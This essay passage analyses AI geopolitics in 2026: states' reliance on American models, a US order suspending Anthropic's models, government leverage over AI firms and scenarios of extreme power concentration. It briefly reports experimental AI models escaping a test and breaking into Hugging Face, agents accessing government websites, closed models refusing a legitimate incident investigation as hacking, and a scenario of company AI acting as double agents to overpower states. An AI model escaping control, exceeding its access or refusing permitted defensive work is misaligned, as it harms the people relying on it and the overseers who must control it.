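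Other national programs have the same weakness. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security in which about 70 percent of projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. The center concluded that countries that build data centers to avoid relying on American cloud companies mostly end up depending on other American technology.

Britain has excellent researchers, but its most famous AI laboratory, DeepMind, belongs to Alphabet, an American company. Britain's public AI computers have an advertised speed of about 21 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If they achieved a quarter of that, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy all of them for more than seven months. It would probably take much longer, because advertised speeds are usually for less precise arithmetic than training needs. By then the leaders would have moved on to newer models. The flagship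 British machine draws about 5 megawatts, and a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to design a voluntary system under which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days, according to Compliance Week. Anthropic gave officials an early look at its model and worked with them to reduce the risks, according to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic anyway, so HSF Kramer asked how voluntary the system was.

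According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Two weeks later the government exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners, but only for Mythos, the more specialized model. Foreign customers got Fable back on July 1, with tighter safeguards, 19 days after losing it.

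The two sides disagree about why this happened. David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

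According to Just Security, the order most likely rests on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company by letter that it needs a license for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never about access to an AI model. Rozenshtein thinks the legal argument is plausible but far from certain, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use software on American servers.

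Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since the order also cut off Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that more than a hundred technology executives asked the government to lift it because it had taken the best models away from people defending computer networks. But foreign ministries have to plan for what Washington can do as well as what it intends. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, noted that European and Asian customers were looking for more predictable suppliers.

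### Access with conditions

A state that produces AI can get more from selling access selectively than from banning it. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* describes the American system as a de facto licensing regime, in which officials decide whether to allow a model for the public, allow it only for approved users, or ban it. Some leading developers have reportedly let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. An ally that wants access may have to buy American equipment or stop working with a Chinese supplier.

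The Biden administration tried to write such a ranking of countries into law. Its January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration rescinded that May, gave 18 close allies preferential treatment, limited how much computing power most other countries could import, and almost completely shut out countries under an arms embargo. It also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Jared Kaplan, that threshold would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026. The June letter avoided the problem by naming the models it covered.

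Developers can also cut users off without a government order. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face. According to a World Economic Forum article, Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to analyze the attack records, but the models refused because their safeguards treated the investigation as hacking. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The article's author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models, so he has an interest in telling this story. Still, a ministry under attack could face the same refusal.

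States that rely on Chinese models as a fallback could lose access to them. China could stop its companies from publishing their next generation of weights, perhaps after somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese targets. American officials have also talked about restricting access to Chinese models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that they accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable 5's outputs, which Moonshot denies, and suggested the odd idea of using export controls to limit what American companies may import. The American government could then control a dependent state's access to both American and Chinese models.

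### What dependent states can still buy

Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to stop trying to match the frontier and instead buy the ability to run models themselves. They estimate that a national facility for sensitive government work would cost from tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, and that adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. They stress keeping a copy of the weights on domestic machines, since a foreign government can shut down a website that hosts them as easily as a rented service.

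Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3. At $2.25 per chip-hour, a cluster that size costs about $1.3 million a year, so $50 million would rent about 40 of them for a year. That is enough for a good deal of translation, fraud detection and routine network defense, but it would be less useful against an opponent with newer models. In tests by the British and American governments, K3 wrote a fully working attack for none of 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software, while the strongest closed models managed 20.

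Some dependent states will try to build their own alternatives anyway, as they did with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived its own system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. That precedent is discouraging for Washington, but other states would find it harder to repeat with AI. A navigation satellite works for a decade or more, whereas a frontier model falls behind within months, so the builder has to keep paying.

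Another precedent favors countries that rely on foreign AI. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the controls had largely collapsed by 2000 because the methods spread through publications and free software. Woodward and Rogoyski accept the comparison but point out that controls can do harm while they are failing. Nineteen days without the best models did most customers little harm, but a year without them during a wave of AI-assisted hacking could be much worse.

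A government can use much weaker AI against its own citizens than it needs against foreign powers and well-equipped criminals. Last year's model, running on the government's own machines, can read citizens' messages cheaply. A state's dependence on foreign AI therefore gives its dissidents little protection.

### A few months ahead

Companies might also come to challenge states, though they start far behind. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent. In August 2026, the combined annualized sales of OpenAI and Anthropic were around a tenth of 1 percent of the world's income.

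In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that a company could nevertheless suddenly gain the power of a state. Software developers already need AI to find and fix the flaws that AI can discover, and she expects police forces, auditors and armies to come to depend on it in the same way. This dependence is tolerable for now because the leading companies are within a few months of each other, so a government can choose among them. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will represent far more progress.

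At METR's current doubling rate, a three-month lead means the leader's AI can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's can. If research became ten times faster, the same lead would equal 30 months of progress at today's pace, and the leader's AI could handle tasks about 320 times as long. The tenfold figure is invented, and nobody knows whether progress would continue so smoothly.

In Cotra's scenario, neither ordinary institutions nor rival AI systems could defend people against the leading company's AI, so they would have to rely on that same AI for protection. If the company had trained it to obey the chief executive, the police and the army would be using something like double agents. The company could also sell nothing and have its best system design new weapons.

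Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the idea of a decisive lead, arguing that the race has no finish line and that competitors will copy whatever the leader does, as the Soviet Union did when it ended America's nuclear monopoly after four years. It also puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two or three months, down from 12 to 14 months. This is a good argument against the view that being ahead is enough, but Cotra's worry depends on what the leader does before the others catch up. Three months might be enough to break into every important network in a country, but it is a short time to build factories and mass-produce weapons. She acknowledges that much depends on how fast progress becomes.

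She proposes two laws. One would require companies to sell anyone any model they use internally, so that no company could have a secret workforce much better than its customers'. The other would require them to train models to obey the law instead of the company, and to have internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. Outsiders would have to verify that companies complied with either law.

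A duty to sell to everyone would make restricted release difficult, and could have put Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals as well as defenders. It would also help customers only in proportion to what they could spend on running the model. Training models to obey the law avoids these problems, but somebody has to decide what the law requires when the president and the courts disagree. One of Cotra's readers, commenting as Linch, thought governments were more likely to take over AI companies, fully or partly, than to be overpowered by them.

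### What governments can do to a company

The events of 2026 mostly support Linch. A single letter made Anthropic withdraw its best products within hours. Earlier in the year the government tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", and in June Anthropic was still fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. In October, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. By early December, according to the newsletter Transformer, members of Congress had made three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, though none had become law.

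The government can also control what the companies need. It decides which chips may leave the country, and could in principle decide who gets them at home. Data centers need power, permits and land, so a company that spends $40 billion a year on compute can hardly move out of the government's reach. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that the June ban settled that the government, not the companies, will decide which models are too dangerous. It also calls the government's methods inadequate, because without a proper law officials have to improvise with export controls.

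Every use of this power has a drawback. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a state which relies on private experts can't fully control them and still get the full benefit of their expertise. If it leaves them alone, they may neglect the technologies it wants, develop ones it doesn't want, or let technology reach its rivals. If it supervises them closely, it loses some of their speed and expertise. Rapid technical change pushes governments toward light rules, while competition with a rival power pushes them toward tighter control, so governments tend to keep changing their approach. Johansen and Kruck developed this argument from the history of American autonomous weapons.

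The June order fits their account. By barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's models, the government may have kept out some of the researchers who could have fixed the flaw it was worried about. In September the government took a looser approach. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a White House lunch on September 29 at which AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" pledge. The pledge left audits to the companies' boards, and no public authority would receive reports or impose penalties. A few days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had gained access to websites belonging to the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

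Few dependent states could have had even the first of these effects. Anthropic's yearly revenue of $65 billion is larger than the budgets of most African governments. Such a government can ban Claude at home, but it can't inspect Anthropic's models, question its executives or cut off its chip supply, and the ban would mostly hurt its own citizens.

### How long that power lasts

Governments can control AI companies partly because frontier training still takes so much equipment. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to advanced AI, but his analysis also applies to milder rules.

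He starts from the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors can find. Running the finished model may take only a few, and nobody knows how to prove that a company has deleted every copy. A government therefore has its best chance to act before a dangerous model exists. It could lose that chance if chips spread too widely to track, if better methods let small clusters train such models, or if developers learned to train one model across many sites. It could also lose the will to act if voters came to depend on AI or companies grew influential enough to block new rules.

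Barnett considers company influence reversible. But he thinks it would be hard to recover chips that had already spread, and almost impossible to undo better training methods or the release of a dangerous model. Nobody would know in advance which step was the last one. For now a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips, so he thinks governments could still keep track of new ones. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint.

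Cheaper training helps a small laboratory escape notice, but a company that wants to stay in the lead still needs enormous data centers, which are easy to find. Governments are therefore likely to lose control of AI with last year's abilities long before they lose control of the companies at the frontier. An exception would be a company whose AI the army could no longer do without, as in Cotra's scenario, because officials would hesitate to shut it down even if they knew where its data centers were.

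Some of Barnett's remedies would also widen the gap between states. He suggests that governments limit sales of AI chips to small buyers and have them rent computing power from large data centers instead. That would make chips much easier to track, but it would also deny a small country the machines that Woodward and Rogoyski want it to buy, and leave it renting from companies that one letter can shut down.

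### Fewer than 25 people

If AI became powerful enough, the main question might be which few people controlled it. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post for the newsletter of the research group Forethought, nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that somebody builds superintelligence this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. If there were a 40 percent chance that both assumptions held, the chance that they held and so few people took control would be about 9 percent. Worlds in which people failed to control AI would need a separate estimate.

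Presidents, prime ministers or dictators take part in most of these scenarios. In the two likeliest, either an autocratic country pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI developer. Routes led by company chiefs alone total just about 8 percent, mainly because the company's home government would probably notice the threat and could act against it.

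These numbers are partly gut estimates, and the simple model behind some of them also uses gut estimates as inputs. The post gives wide ranges, and there is no record of similar events to check them against. The ordering is more useful than the figures, and it agrees with what happened in 2026, when officials could stop Anthropic in an evening and the company could only argue against the decision. The ordering would be less reliable in a fast takeoff, where a government might not notice a company's lead in time.

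### Which incumbents the costs protect

The high cost of frontier AI protects the governments of the United States and China more than any others. Most of the data centers are on their territory, and both governments can decide which foreigners use the AI. This advantage should last as long as the best models need large numbers of scarce chips, but it may not extend beyond the government to the rest of the state. If a president and a company together control the best AI, Congress, the courts and the voters could lose their established power even if no foreign or domestic challenger gains any.

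Rich dependent states such as Britain and the Emirates can run good models of their own and keep most domestic challengers in check. But they become more exposed to the producers, who can withdraw a service that more of their defense and economy relies on. They can still bargain with assets such as chip-making machines, energy, money or a large market. A poorer dependent autocracy is in a similar position abroad, but it can use cheap older models to watch its people, so its rulers may think the trade-off is worthwhile.

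Poor states with weak institutions are in the worst position. The gangs and insurgents they face can get drones and download AI models, while the states themselves have few technicians to repair their networks and little that AI-producing states need. Because models cost little to copy, these states' governments can get useful tools too, but they lack the staff to use many of them. They could end up both dominated by a few giant states, as Orwell feared, and weakened by cheap weapons, as he hoped.
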